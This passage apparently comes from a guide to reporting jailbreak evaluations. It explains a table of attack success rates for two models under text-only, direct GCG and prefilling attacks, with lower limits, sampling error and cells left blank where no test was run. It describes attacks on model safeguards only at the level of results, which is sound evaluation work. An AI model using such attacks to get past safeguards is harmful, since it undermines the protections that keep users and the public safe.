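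The last row contains ranges because nobody has observed the best possible attack on either model. In this example, at least one of the four attacks succeeded on 88% of requests to A, so A's lower limit is 88%. The two text-only attacks set B's lower limit at 60%. These limits apply to the 200 requests tested. For harmful requests in general, sampling error could bring B's lower limit down to about 53%. Results from retraining would need a separate row.

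The table has no average and no overall rank. Readers can compare A and B in the first three rows, where the attackers had the same access. The share of requests on which at least one text-only attack succeeded was 15 percentage points higher for B than for A, give or take about 10 points, even though B had filters and A didn't. The ranges in the last row overlap, so the table doesn't support a ranking for attackers who have the weights.

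If an evaluator with inside access later runs the same direct GCG test on B and gets 90%, the researchers can fill in that cell, with the evaluator's name and the date. A would then rank as more robust under direct GCG by 10 points, give or take about 7. The prefilling cell would stay blank until the provider allowed prefilling or an evaluator with special access tested it.
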